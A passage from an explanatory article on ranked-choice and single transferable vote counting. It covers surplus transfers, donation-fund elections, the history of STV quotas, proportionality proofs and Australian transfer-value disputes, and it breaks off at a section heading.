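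Apple filed two more versions in March 2021. All three needed at least 171,592 valid signatures by May 8, 2022, and Ballotpedia's *Missouri Ranked Choice Voting and Changes in Composition for State Legislature Initiative* records that the effort fell short. A later petition from Apple, which the state cleared for signatures in February 2023, did not reach the 2024 ballot either, according to Ballotpedia. The state's legislators instead asked voters to ban ranked-choice voting, as Michigan Public (2024) reported that June, and Missourians approved the ban in November.

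Unlike the first version, the two versions from March 2021 would have given each legislator's vote in the chamber a weight based on the number of votes that legislator received at the last election. A popular candidate's extra supporters would still not have helped elect an ally, but they would have increased the candidate's voting weight in the legislature. In the three-seat example, A would have cast 60 votes, and D and E together would have cast 40.

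## Is the surplus still wasted when winners share a prize in proportion to their votes?

Apple's later petitions would have given popular legislators extra weight in the chamber because a seat cannot be divided. An elimination-only count has a different effect when the prize is money, which can be divided.

Suppose the 100 voters in the three-seat example are dividing $10,000 among five charities, A to E. The organisers eliminate the weakest charities until three remain, then pay each in proportion to its final votes. A finishes with 60 votes, D with 22 and E with 18, so A receives $6,000, D $2,200 and E $1,800. The 60 voters who won only one of the three council seats now direct 60 percent of the money. The 28 votes that were surplus in the council election each direct $100, the same as every other vote.

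Vote management also matters much less. If 15 of A's voters rank B first, B outlasts E, and the final count is A 41, B 19 and D 40. If 39 do, A is eliminated and B finishes with 60. These switches would change who wins seats on a council, but with a shared fund the majority's charities receive $6,000 in total each time, and the switches only affect how they divide it.

Sharing the prize in proportion to votes avoids wasting the surplus of any solid coalition that still has a candidate at the end, because all of its ballots then count for its own candidates. Its share of the money equals its share of the votes, or slightly more if other people's ballots have exhausted. With three winners, a coalition with more than a quarter of the votes is certain to keep at least one candidate, but a smaller one may lose all of its candidates. If four charities have 27, 27, 26 and 20 votes, the last is eliminated,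 and its 20 supporters direct no money unless they ranked one of the others.

### Why a quota suits a shared fund badly

STV would choose A, B and D from the same ballots. It transfers each winner's votes beyond the quota, so no charity would finish with more than 26. Dividing the fund by these final totals would give each winner about a third. 54 voters ranked A first and only 4 ranked B first, but the two would receive about the same amount. The majority's charities would get about two thirds of the money, although the majority has only 60 percent of the votes.

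In the two-winner election where 99 voters rank A first and B second and one votes for C, elimination alone would divide a $10,000 fund sensibly, giving A $9,900 and C $100. STV would leave A and B with one quota of votes each, so each would get $5,000, even though all 99 voters preferred A to B.

Organisers could still choose the winners by STV, then divide the prize using a new count instead of STV's final totals. Every ballot would return to full value and count for its highest-ranked winner. In the three-seat example, A would then have 56 votes, B 4 and D 40, and the majority's share would be back to 60 percent.

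### The Effective Altruism Forum's donation elections

The Effective Altruism Forum is a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs it, has held votes since 2023 on how to divide a fund among charities.

In the first election, 341 people distributed points among the charities they supported, and the organisers scaled the points so that every voter had the same total. They then repeatedly removed the charity with the fewest points and scaled up its supporters' points for the remaining charities, until three were left. For example, if a voter had given three charities 6, 2 and 2 points, removing the first would change the other two to 5 and 5, and removing the second would give the third all 10. The final three charities shared $34,856 in proportion to their points. Rethink Priorities, a research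 organisation, received $12,848, a fund for new charities $11,351 and the Animal Welfare Fund $10,657.

About 27 percent of the voters gave no points to any of the three winners. The organisers treated them as if they had divided their points equally among the winners. Leaving these voters out would not have changed any charity's share by much more than a percentage point.

The points caused a different problem, because a voter who gave 60 percent to one charity and 40 percent to another could help the second eliminate the first. One participant avoided this by giving almost everything to a top choice, almost all of the rest to a second choice, and so on, which amounts to ranking them. Few others did this, and the median voter gave the top choice only twice as many points as the next.

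For 2024 the organisers replaced points with an ordinary ranked ballot. Under the rules in *Donation Election* (Tremlett and Howard, 2024), they used elimination alone until three charities remained, then divided the pot among those three in proportion to their votes. The example in the rules gives charities with 305, 201 and 157 votes 45, 29 and 26 percent of the pot, but the correct shares are 46, 30 and 24. The next year's rules, *Donation Election 2025* (2025), repeat the same figures.

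According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), 485 people voted, but only 359 had ranked one of the three winners. The payments correspond to 133, 116 and 110 votes. The last charity to go out was the Against Malaria Foundation, and 48 of its ballots moved to the winners, so the standings one round earlier can be worked out too:

| | First choices | With four left | With three left | Payment |
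|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 106 | 133 | $9,484 |
| Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 105 | 116 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 100 | 110 | $7,844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | at least 48 | out | $0 |

Rethink Priorities had fewer first-choice votes than the malaria charity but received the most money. More than three quarters of its final votes came from people whose first choice had been eliminated, so transfers mattered a great deal even though no surplus was transferred.

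Surplus transfers wouldn't have changed the winners. With 485 votes and three places, the quota is 122, and no charity reached it until only three were left.

The other 126 voters, 26 percent of the total, directed none of the money. The organisers had dropped the 2023 practice of spreading such votes evenly. Restoring it would have cost Rethink Priorities about $250, so the payments would have changed little. One commenter was surprised that so many people had no preference among the leading charities, and guessed that some had voted early and never updated their ballots.

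### Voting with the score on display

Voters in 2024 could come back as often as they liked. Once 100 people had voted, a banner on the Forum's front page showed the running totals for the top three charities, and readers could expand it to see the others. Expanding it sometimes changed the order at the top, because when a fourth charity was restored, the ballots that had transferred from it returned to it. In the final figures, Rethink Priorities leads the Animal Welfare Fund by 17 votes when three charities are shown, but by only one when four are shown.

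Tremlett and Howard expressly allowed tactical voting. Someone who disliked the charity in third place could move the fourth-placed charity to the top of their ballot to help it overtake. A commenter defended this, arguing that nobody can tell what a voter's real preferences are. But the organisers banned voting from two accounts, reserved the right to cancel votes from organised blocs, and kept the closing time secret so that people would not wait until the last minute. Tremlett also promised that staff who knew the deadline would not vote after the evening before the final day.

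With a running total, voters can see how many others have switched instead of guessing, and can switch back if too many have. This makes tactical switching easier, but a large group has much less to gain from it than in a council election, because its share of the fund is already safe. Tactical switching matters most to small groups whose only plausible charity is close to the cutoff.

Ties are also easier to handle with money than with seats. When Lorenzo Buonanno, a Forum user, asked what would happen if two charities tied for third, Howard first suggested splitting the pot four ways, which a council with three seats could not do. Buonanno then pointed out that ties can happen in any round, and that which charity is removed first can affect everything afterwards. Howard settled on breaking ties at random.

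### Objections to the count

In a comment on Tremlett's *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (2025), Jonathan B objected that this kind of count looks only at each voter's current top choice and can eliminate a charity that most voters prefer to its rivals. Another user, Jason, suggested checking the 2024 ballots, and Jonathan B found that the count had picked the right three charities but in the wrong order. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which came third, beat every other charity in head-to-head comparisons, including Rethink Priorities by 50.3 percent to 49.7 percent.

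Jonathan B then suggested dividing the money by these head-to-head results, which would have given each winner almost a third. Such a formula brings back the unfairness that proportional payment removes. In the three-seat example, A beats D and E by 60 to 40, and D beats E by 55 to 45 among the voters who ranked either. Adding up each charity's percentages and dividing by the total gives A 40 percent of the fund, D about 32 and E about 28. The 60 voters would direct only 40 percent of the money, because the smaller group had two charities left in the final three.

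Jonathan B's other complaint, that stopping at three is "pretty arbitrary", is harder to answer. If the organisers had stopped at four in 2024, the Against Malaria Foundation would have received at least $3,400. If they had stopped at two, the Shrimp Welfare Project would have been eliminated and most of its votes would have moved to the Animal Welfare Fund, which would then have received the largest payment instead of Rethink Priorities. The law fixes the number of seats in a council election, but a prize fund doesn't need to have three winners. After the 2023 vote, one organiser tentatively favoured dropping the limit.

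A Forum post, *Allocate Donation Election Funds by Proportional Representation*, proposed paying every charity in proportion to its first-choice votes. On the three-seat ballots, A would get 54 percent of the money, D 22, E 18, B 4 and C 2, with no eliminations or exhausted ballots. The post argued that this would end tactical voting, because a vote for an unpopular charity would still send it money.

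One reply pointed out that donors could get the same result by giving directly to their favourite charities. But most voters aren't donors. In 2025, 314 people voted and only 44 gave to the fund.

Another reply objected, more convincingly, that if only the first choice counts, voters have no reason to think about any other charity and the organisers learn almost nothing about their lower preferences. Jason similarly argued that encouraging discussion and finding out what the community wants probably matter more than where this particular money goes. The rule of three also gives voters no reason to think about charities that have no chance of finishing in the top three.

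The organisers kept the 2024 method for 2025. Tremlett's *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (2025) reports the most recent result: the Animal Welfare Fund received $6,693.75, and the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation received $4,259.66 each. These payments are exactly 44, 28 and 28 percent of the total, so the two smaller ones may be equal only because the organisers rounded the shares.

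The malaria foundation had a funding gap of $462 million, so there was little reason to cap its votes on the grounds that it could not use more money.

### Delegates in the 2020 primaries

The same idea was tried on a much larger scale in 2020, when, Santucci reports, five states used ranked ballots in their Democratic presidential primaries. These primaries help decide how many delegates each candidate sends to the party convention that chooses the nominee. Officials eliminated the weakest candidates until everyone left had at least 15 percent of the vote, the minimum under party rules, then divided the delegates in proportion to the final totals. A popular candidate could win many delegates, so votes beyond any quota still counted. Santucci compares the result to a proportional system in which voters rank parties.

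*Auditing Hamiltonian Elections* (2021) includes an example with 75,608 ballots that shows what the rankings add:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50,000 | 50,000 | 57,532 |
| Bob | 9,630 | 15,630 | 15,630 |
| Dee | 8,378 | 8,378 | out |
| Cal | 7,600 | out | out |
| No candidate left | 0 | 1,600 | 2,446 |

Only Ann starts with at least 15 percent of the vote. Without rankings, Ann would take every delegate, and the third of voters who chose someone else would get none. With rankings, Cal is eliminated first, and 6,000 of Cal's ballots move to Bob, who rises from 12.7 percent to 20.7 percent. Dee is eliminated next, and most of Dee's ballots move to Ann. With ten delegates, Ann would get eight and Bob two.

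A threshold has one clear advantage over a fixed number of winners, because a solid coalition needs only 15 percent of the votes to be sure of keeping a candidate, compared with more than 25 percent when there are three winners. But 15 percent is as arbitrary a choice as three winners, and a group with 14 percent can still end up with nothing. The 2,446 voters who ranked neither Ann nor Bob had no effect on how the delegates were divided.

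Many parliaments elected by party lists lose votes in a similar way, because parties below a threshold of 3 to 5 percent win no seats. In *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds*, Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues (2025) compared ways of using voters' second and later choices to reallocate those votes, testing them on ballots they collected during France's 2024 European election. One of the three rules they found most attractive removes parties one at a time, much as the Democrats removed candidates. They call it STV, but it doesn't need to transfer surpluses, because a party with more votes gets more seats.

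## How does the single transferable vote put the surplus to work?

A council seat doesn't grow with its holder's vote, so A's 28 surplus votes can help the majority only if they go to another candidate. Under STV, officials pass them on. The count works like this:

1. Work out the quota and keep it fixed.
2. Count each ballot for its first preference, and give a seat to every candidate who has reached the quota.
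3. If a winner has a surplus, move all of that winner's ballots to the next-ranked candidates still in the race, but reduce their value so that together they carry only the surplus. Give a seat to anyone who now reaches the quota.
4. If no surplus is left to move and seats are still empty, eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes. Move those ballots on at whatever value they have by then, and look for winners again.
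5. Stop when every seat is full. If there are only as many candidates left as empty seats, they all win.

The reduced value in step 3 is the transfer value, which is the surplus divided by the winner's total. A has 54 votes and needs 26, so each of A's ballots moves on with 28/54 of a vote, or about 0.52. The other 0.48 stays behind to pay for A's seat. (Officials could instead pick out 28 whole ballots, and places that use STV differ over which ballots should move and what they should be worth.)

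| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| B | 4 | 21.63 | 34 | 26 |
| C | 2 | 12.37 | out | out |
| D | 22 | 22 | 22 | 40 |
| E | 18 | 18 | 18 | out |
| No candidate left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A wins a seat in the first round. Of A's ballots, 34 rank B next and 20 rank C, so B gains 17.63 votes from A's surplus and C gains 10.37. No other candidate has reached the quota of 26, so C, who is in last place, is eliminated. All of C's votes transfer to B, who now has 34 and wins the second seat. B's 8 surplus votes cannot transfer because none of those voters ranked D or E. D then beats E for the remaining seat.

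The 60 voters get two seats and the 40 get one, whereas elimination alone gave the 60 one seat and the 40 two. B wins with 4 first preferences while E loses with 18 because 28 of the 34 votes that elect B come from A's supporters. Under elimination alone, those 28 votes had no effect on the result.

### Why the surplus moves first

Suppose officials held back A's surplus and eliminated the weakest candidates first. C would go out with 2 votes, which would skip A and go to B. B would go out next, with 6. Officials could then release A's 28 votes, but everyone else named on those ballots would already be out, and D and E would take the other two seats. The majority would be no better off than under elimination alone. As Morton (2025) explains in *The Australian Vote*, this is why the usual rule is to transfer surpluses before eliminating anyone else.

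The 2 ballots that rank C first and A second skip A and go to B at full value, because A already has a seat and any vote added to A's 26 would only create a new surplus to transfer. These two voters therefore use none of their ballots' weight to elect A, even though A is their second choice. This allows free riding, in which voters give a lower rank to a favourite they expect to win anyway, to save their ballot's weight for other candidates.

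Each winner takes exactly one quota of votes out of the count, which leaves the remaining voters in much the same position as before. After A wins, 74 votes are left to fill two seats. A new election with those votes and seats would have a quota of 25, one vote lower than the original. Morton proves that, as long as no ballots exhaust, recalculating the quota after a win never raises it and lowers it by at most half as many votes as there are seats. With 50,000 votes and six seats, the quota starts at 7,143, and recalculating it with one seat left would still give 7,143. So officials lose almost nothing by fixing the quota at the start.

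### Hill, Andræ, Hare and Droop

The parts of this count were invented separately. Tideman (1995), in *The Single Transferable Vote*, credits the earliest known version to Thomas Wright Hill, an English schoolmaster who devised it in 1819 to elect the committee of a Birmingham club. Hoag and Hallett (1926), in *Proportional Representation*, reprint the club's rule. Each member signed a slip naming the person they wanted on the committee, and anyone with five votes was elected. If someone had more than five, the president drew the extra slips by lot and returned them to their signers, who nominated somebody else. Once no surplus was left, slips that had elected nobody were also returned so their signers could choose again.

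Hill's members could choose again because they were in the room. Voters in a secret ballot can't, so they have to write down their later choices in advance. Carl Andræ, a mathematician who was then Denmark's finance minister, worked this out for the Danish constitution of 1855. The chairman divided the votes by the seats, dropped any fraction to get the quota, and drew the ballots from an urn one at a time. When a candidate reached the quota, the chairman set those ballots aside. He then struck the winner's name from the top of any later ballot and counted the next name, so no winner could pile up a surplus. But Andræ's method had no eliminations, and the remaining seats went to the candidates with the most votes, provided they had more than half the quota.

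That omission would matter in the three-seat example. Andræ's quota would be 33, so A's last 21 ballots would pass to B and C. On an average draw, B would finish with about 17 votes and C with about 10. D and E would take the other two seats with 22 and 18 votes, because the majority's spare votes would be split between B and C with no way to recombine them.

Thomas Hare, a London barrister, published much the same system in 1857 without knowing of Andræ's. In 1865 he added the rule that removes the weakest candidates one by one. In the three-seat example, that rule transfers C's votes to B and elects A, B and D, even with the quota at 33. Hare became famous for the system. According to Hoag and Hallett, Andræ told his son it was ridiculous that something so simple should make "a big noise".

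The last change was a smaller quota, which Droop proposed in 1868. A larger quota makes winners keep votes they don't need, and Droop argued in 1881 that it also gives parties a reason to share out their first preferences, "the very thing which preferential voting is intended to render unnecessary". Several Danes had told him that this was happening under Andræ's system, where only a few hundred electors gathered in one place and did a lot of calculating about how to distribute their votes. Droop thought that in an English town with tens of thousands of voters the same work would be expensive and would give power to party committees.

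Tideman shows the difference the quota makes with an example of 100 voters and three seats. Two Republicans have 32 and 21 first preferences, two Democrats have 24 and 23, and every voter ranks both of their own party's candidates above the other party's. Under Hare's quota of 33, nobody qualifies, so the Republican with 21 votes is eliminated and the Democrats win two seats with 47 percent of the vote. Under Droop's quota of 26, the leading Republican wins immediately and passes 6 surplus votes to the second Republican, who then has 27 and wins too.

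According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Hare vs Droop*, nearly all STV elections now use Droop's quota, though some people still prefer Hare's because its results are typically slightly more proportional. That is plausible, since Hare's larger quota makes big parties use more votes on each seat and leaves them with fewer for the last one. Tideman reports another objection to Droop's quota, that it leaves one group of voters, as large as each of the groups that won a seat, without a representative. He answers that a single-seat election does the same, since barely more than half the votes is enough to win it. *The Expanding Approvals Rule*, a 2017 paper on a rival method, defends Droop's quota on similar grounds, pointing out that it gives a slight majority of voters a slight majority of the seats.

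### A seat for every quota

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Dummett named the system's central guarantee proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC). If a solid coalition has at least ℓ quotas of votes, where ℓ is a whole number, PSC requires that at least ℓ of its candidates win, or all of them if it has fewer than ℓ. Tideman writes that this property is what justifies calling STV proportional representation. In *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (1994), Woodall calls it STV's most important property and says that any fair election rule must have it.

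PSC doesn't mention parties. Raftery, Ševčíková and Silverman (2021), in *The vote Package*, point out that the group could share a region, a sex or a career stage, and that its members need not think of themselves as a group. They describe how, in the early 1980s, members of the Royal Statistical Society elected six people at a time to its council, with up to six votes each. A seventh candidate once stood against the six official ones and won votes from about a quarter of the members, but lost because the other three quarters voted for the official list. The society then switched to STV, under which just over one seventh of the votes is enough for one of six seats, and the same candidate won at the next election.

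The proof that STV satisfies PSC is a simple case of a more general proof in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026). The STV proof tracks where the coalition's votes are. Suppose there are V votes and k seats, and the coalition has at least ℓ × Q votes and at least ℓ candidates.

As in an elimination-only count, no part of a coalition ballot can go to an outsider while any coalition candidate is still in the race. Each coalition candidate who wins keeps at most Q of the coalition's votes. So if j have won, those still in the race together hold at least (ℓ − j) × Q of these votes.

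**Eliminations stop in time.** Suppose eliminations have left only ℓ of the coalition's candidates, counting the j who have won. The other ℓ − j share at least (ℓ − j) × Q votes, an average of at least one quota each, so at least one of them has a quota. Officials give that candidate a seat before they eliminate anybody else. The same reasoning applies to the rest, so the coalition always has at least ℓ candidates who have won or are still in the race.

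The seats cannot all be filled before the coalition wins ℓ of them. Suppose k candidates reach the quota and fill all the seats, but fewer than ℓ of them belong to the coalition. The winners keep k × Q votes, and since (k + 1) × Q is more than V, fewer than Q votes are left over. But the coalition still has a candidate in the race and has used at most ℓ − 1 quotas, so it must have at least Q votes left, which is a contradiction. The count can also end because the remaining candidates exactly fill the empty seats. In that case they all win, and the coalition again has at least ℓ seats.

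In the three-seat example, 60 votes contain two quotas of 26 and 40 votes contain one, so PSC guarantees the first group two seats and the second group one. Neither group has to coordinate its first preferences. If 39 of A's supporters put B first, the majority loses a seat under elimination alone. Under the single transferable vote, B wins with 43 votes, and the surplus of 17 moves to A, raising A from 15 votes to 32, enough to win.

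### Coalitions that almost agree

PSC protects a group only if its members put exactly the same candidates on top. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (Brill and Peters, 2023) quotes a 2006 complaint by Tideman about voters who would belong to a coalition if they hadn't placed one extra candidate among their top choices. Even if the count eliminates that candidate early, these voters' support "counts for nothing" under PSC. Brill and Peters also mention vote splitting in Irish STV elections, which might make large solid coalitions quite rare, so the problem could be common.

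Micha and Kizilkaya prove that STV gives such groups a stronger guarantee, which they call robust PSC. Under robust PSC, a group gets at least the number of seats it would deserve if it were solid, minus one for each outside candidate whom any member ranks above one of the group's own candidates.

Suppose 1,000 voters fill nine seats, so the quota is 101. A party has seven candidates and 650 supporters, but 300 of those supporters rank a popular independent somewhere among the seven. Only the other 350 form a solid coalition, so proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) guarantees the party three seats. Robust PSC counts all 650 supporters, who make up six full quotas, and subtracts one seat for the independent, so it guarantees the party five. If the 300 had been split between two independents, it would guarantee four.

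The proof is the same as before, except that the group's ballots can now go to one candidate outside the group, the independent. If the independent wins, at most one quota of the group's votes stays there, so the group loses at most one seat. If the independent is eliminated, the votes transfer back to the group's candidates.

Micha and Kizilkaya also show that no rule can always keep the loss below one seat for each outsider. In their example, four voters fill three seats from four candidates. The voters all rank the candidates in the same circular order, but each starts at a different point. With an unrounded quota of one vote, the four voters together deserve three seats. If any winner is treated as the outsider, the other three candidates include the one loser, so they hold only two seats.

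Transferring surpluses doesn't make STV the most proportional method by every test. Brill and Peters propose a requirement based on how high candidates stand on the ballots. For instance, if a group deserves two seats and all its members have the same losing candidate in their top five, at least two winners must each be in some member's top five. STV can fail this test, while the expanding approvals rule, which counts voters' top choices, then their top two, then their top three and so on, always passes it.

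But the expanding approvals rule fails robust PSC. Micha and Kizilkaya give an example with eight voters and four seats. Six of the voters rank x in their top three, and the only candidates any of them rank above x are a and b. The expanding approvals rule elects a, b and two candidates other than x. STV would elect x, because the surplus from a and b is enough to take x well beyond the quota. Micha and Kizilkaya have designed a method that passes both tests, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of seats.

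### What the guarantee leaves open

PSC guarantees nothing for votes that don't add up to a whole quota. Suppose three parties with 46, 31 and 23 supporters compete for three seats, and each party's voters rank its leader first and its deputy second. The quota is 26, so the first two leaders win, and their deputies inherit 20 and 5 votes. The deputy with 5 is eliminated, and those 5 votes decide the last seat. If they go to the first party's deputy, that party wins a second seat by 25 votes to 23. If they go to the third party's leader, that party wins a seat it wasn't guaranteed. With only two solid groups this can't happen, except through rounding, because the groups' leftover votes add up to one quota and their full quotas account for every seat.

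Rounding the quota can change the result, though. In another of Tideman's examples, 80 voters fill seven seats, and 41 of them prefer the four Republicans to the four Democrats. The exact quota is 10, so 41 votes should win four seats. The whole-number quota is 11, and 41 votes make up only three quotas. The Republicans receive 11, 11, 11 and 8 first preferences, which leaves no surplus for the fourth candidate, and the Democrats take four seats with 39 votes. Rounding also makes the result depend on the size of the electorate. Janson describes a nine-seat election in which a party with 71 votes out of 101 wins six seats, but would win seven if every ballot were copied ten times.

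Voters also have to rank enough names. If all 54 of A's supporters had marked only A, the 28 surplus votes would have exhausted, B would have gone out with 6, and D and E would have won. Droop stated explicitly that every elector of the party must list all of its candidates, in some order. Voters can also gain by ranking candidates from the other side. B's last 8 votes exhausted, but if more than 6 of them had gone to E, E would have beaten D, and the majority would have chosen which opponent took the third seat.

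Woodall explains that STV uses a later preference only after every candidate the voter ranked higher has been elected or eliminated, so ranking more candidates can neither help nor harm those already listed. Most supporters of STV value this property highly, but Dummett called it "quite unreasonable" in a letter.

STV therefore does little for a compromise candidate. In an example from Woodall, 36 percent of voters rank P first, 34 percent Q and 30 percent R, and all of them rank S second. S would easily beat each of the others in a two-way race, but has no first preferences and is eliminated at once. With two seats, P and Q win. Woodall thinks this is right, because P and Q each have more than a third of the votes and PSC requires that both win. He thinks S should win a single seat, but STV would not elect S then either.

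The order of elimination is harder to defend. Woodall gives a two-seat election with 54 voters in which two of the six candidates tie for last place with 8 votes each. Depending on which of them is eliminated, the count elects two entirely different pairs of winners. PSC rules out neither result, because no solid coalition has the 18 votes that make a quota.

The size of a surplus can itself change who is last, with perverse effects. In another of Woodall's examples, 300 voters fill two seats:

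| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 90 | J, L |
| 30 | J, K |
| 59 | K, M |
| 51 | L, K |
| 70 | M |

Woodall uses the exact quota, which is 100. J wins with 120 votes, and 15 of the 20 surplus votes go to L and 5 to K. L then has 66 votes and K has 64, so K is eliminated, and K's 59 first-preference ballots go to M, who wins the second seat. If 24 more people vote for M, the quota rises to 108 and J's surplus shrinks to 12, of which L gets 9 and K gets 3. K then has 62 votes and L has 60, so L is eliminated instead. L's 51 first-preference ballots go to K, and M loses the seat to K by 113 to 94 because of the extra votes for M.

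## Which of the winner's ballots should move, and at what value?

A's surplus was easy to pass on because all 54 of A's ballots were first preferences worth one vote each, so each could transfer at the same value of 28/54 of a vote, or about 0.52. B's surplus is harder to pass on because B's ballots differ in value. B wins with 34 votes, 8 more than the quota, from 60 ballots. A's supporters cast 54 of those ballots, which are now worth about 0.52 each and 28 votes together. Of these 54 ballots, 34 came directly from A and 20 came through C. The other 6 ballots, 4 first preferences for B and 2 that started with C, are still worth a full vote each.

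In the original example, none of these 60 voters ranked D or E, so B's surplus could not be transferred. Suppose each of them had ranked either D or E fourth. Officials would then have to decide which of the 60 ballots to transfer, and at what value, to move the 8 surplus votes. D leads E by 22 to 18, so E needs more than 6 of the 8 votes to take the last seat. The transfer rule occasionally determines who wins.

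### Drawing whole ballots

The oldest method is to move as many whole ballots as there are surplus votes and leave the rest with the winner. Cambridge, Massachusetts, counted this way from 1941 through 2025. According to the City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Municipal Elections*, officials number the winner's ballots in the order they were counted, which is set by a random draw of precincts. They divide the winner's total by the surplus, round to the nearest whole number n, and transfer every nth ballot. If that does not move enough, they go through the pile again, starting with ballot n + 1.

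For A's 54 ballots and surplus of 28, n would be 2. The even-numbered ballots would supply 27 votes, and ballot 3 would supply the last one.

A different order would move different ballots. Of A's ballots, 34 rank B next and 20 rank C. A random draw of 28 would usually send 17 or 18 to B. But if it sent 12 or fewer, B would be in last place and be eliminated, and C would win the seat instead. (With exactly 13, B and C would tie for last.) C would win about one count in 200. The majority gets two seats either way, because B's ballots and C's ballots transfer to each other, but chance can decide whether B or C is elected.

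In a large election, the luck of a random draw matters only when a race is close. If a winner has 10,000 ballots and a surplus of 4,000, and the voters split evenly between two next choices, a random draw sends 2,000 votes to each on average. About one time in twenty, it will miss by 48 or more. Each vote one candidate gains is a vote the other loses, so the gap between them then changes by at least 96 votes.

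Ireland and Malta also move whole ballots, but they leave less to chance. Officials sort the ballots by next choice and take a proportional number from each pile. From A's ballots they would send 18 to B and 10 to C. Chance affects only later preferences, which may differ between the 18 ballots that move to B and the 16 that stay with A.

How much this matters has been disputed. Farrell and McAllister (2003), in *The 1983 Change in Surplus Vote Transfer Procedures for the Australian Senate*, report that Lakeman, a British campaigner for STV, thought a wrong result extremely unlikely, while a 1986 statistical study by Gallagher and Unwin concluded that nobody could safely ignore the element of chance. The Proportional Representation Society of Australia studied New South Wales elections from the early 1980s, where recounts drew new samples, and found the random element significant.

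Cambridge may soon replace its method. The charter its voters adopted in 2025 lets the election commissioners choose a different one, and they must vote on any change at least six months before the November 2027 election. Computers already run the count in seconds, so the extra arithmetic of a fractional rule would add little time.

### Moving only the last ballots to arrive

A second question is whether all of a winner's ballots should be eligible for transfer. Under the last-parcel rule, only the ballots that arrived most recently can move. B had 21.63 votes before C was eliminated, and C's 22 ballots pushed B over the quota. The reasoning behind the rule is that B needed every earlier vote, and the surplus belongs to the voters whose ballots created it.

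Ireland takes its whole ballots from the last parcel. In 1880 J. B. Gregory, a Melbourne mathematician, proposed moving every ballot in the parcel at a fraction of its value instead of drawing some of them. The fraction is the surplus divided by the number of ballots in the parcel. For a candidate who wins on first preferences, the parcel is the whole pile, so A's fraction is 28/54. B's is 8/22, so each of C's ballots would transfer at 0.36 of a vote and the other 38 would stay with B.

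Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory use Gregory's rule. Farrell and McAllister write that Tasmania first used it in 1907 and that the state's earlier STV counts drew whole ballots. Morton, however, credits Andrew Inglis Clark, then the state's attorney-general, with introducing fractional transfers in 1896.

Under the last-parcel rule, the last ballots to arrive may not resemble the winner's other ballots. The best-known case is the 1974 Australian Senate election in Queensland, when officials drew whole ballots from the last parcel only. Neville Bonner, third on the Liberal ticket, reached the quota only when the surplus of the two Liberals above him arrived. Party observers at the count reported that many of the people who had put Bonner first had put Labor candidates next, but officials moved only ballots that had just come from the other Liberals. Malcolm Colston, a Labor candidate,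 narrowly lost the last seat to Glen Sheil of the Country Party.

Farrell and McAllister see good reason to believe that Colston would have won if all of Bonner's ballots had been eligible. Crikey, an Australian news outlet, more cautiously calls this entirely possible, though nobody can know for sure.

### Giving every ballot the same value

When Labor returned to government, it wanted to prevent another result like Colston's. In 1983 a parliamentary committee on electoral reform recommended that the Senate stop sampling and transfer all of a winner's ballots, and Parliament agreed that December with almost no debate. Each ballot's new value was the surplus divided by the number of ballots the winner held. Under this rule, each of B's 60 ballots would transfer at 8/60 of a vote, or 0.133, regardless of its value when B received it. The Senate still uses this rule, called the unweighted inclusive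 Gregory method.

Alastair Fischer, an economist who advised the committee and had urged an end to random sampling, told Farrell and McAllister that he was unaware it was considering this version. Jack Wright, the president of the Proportional Representation Society, warned against it in a letter that a senator read out in the chamber, but Farrell and McAllister call the letter "hardly a model of clarity".

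Dividing the surplus by the number of ballots ignores how much each ballot is still worth, so a ballot that has already helped elect somebody can gain value. Suppose the quota is 6,000 and a candidate holds 10,000 ballots worth 0.05 of a vote each and 9,500 worth a full vote each. The candidate has 500 + 9,500 = 10,000 votes, a surplus of 4,000. Dividing that surplus equally among all 19,500 ballots raises the value of the first 10,000 from 0.05 to 0.205 of a vote each.

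The 10,000 ballots were worth 500 votes when the candidate received them but are worth 2,051 when they move on. Each of their voters had already used 0.95 of a vote on another winner and now has 0.205 to transfer, which adds up to more than one vote. The 9,500 full-value ballots supplied 95 percent of the candidate's votes but carry only 1,949 of the 4,000 surplus votes.

A ballot gains weight whenever the surplus divided by the number of ballots is larger than the value the ballot arrived with. This doesn't happen to B's ballots, since 0.133 is well below 0.52. The risk is greatest when a large party has elected several senators and its ballots, each with little value left, then reach a candidate with many full-value votes.

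This happened in the 2001 election for Western Australia's upper house, which then used the Senate's rule. There, 89 ballots that had already helped elect a Labor candidate reached John Fischer of One Nation worth 0.142 of a vote each and left worth 0.266 each. They carried about 24 votes in total when they should have carried about 3. The effect on the result was negligible, but a much bigger argument broke out over the same transfer.

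Fischer won a seat in the Mining and Pastoral region when Mark Nevill, an independent, was eliminated and 4,397 of Nevill's ballots moved to Fischer. Fischer's surplus was 3,183 votes. (Farrell and McAllister's text has 3,813, but their transfer values fit only the lower number.) That surplus decided the last seat between Robin Chapple, a Green, and Greg Smith, a Liberal, who were 214 votes apart. Officials spread it over all 11,974 of Fischer's ballots, which gave Chapple 1,949 votes and Smith 1,233, and Chapple won.

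Under the last-parcel rule only Nevill's ballots would have moved, and all but 88 of them put Smith above Chapple, so Smith would have won easily. Colston's supporters complained in 1974 that officials had counted only the last parcel, while Smith's complained in 2001 that officials had counted more than that. Each camp preferred the rule that would have elected its own candidate, which is one reason to settle the rule before anyone knows whom it will help.

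A submission published by the Queensland Parliament claims that the unweighted rule kept Larissa Waters, a Green, from winning Queensland's sixth seat in the 2007 Senate election. Its author supports changing the rules and relies on a private recount by other methods, so the claim is weaker evidence than the 2001 case, where the official figures show how the ballots would have moved.

### Keeping track of what each ballot is worth

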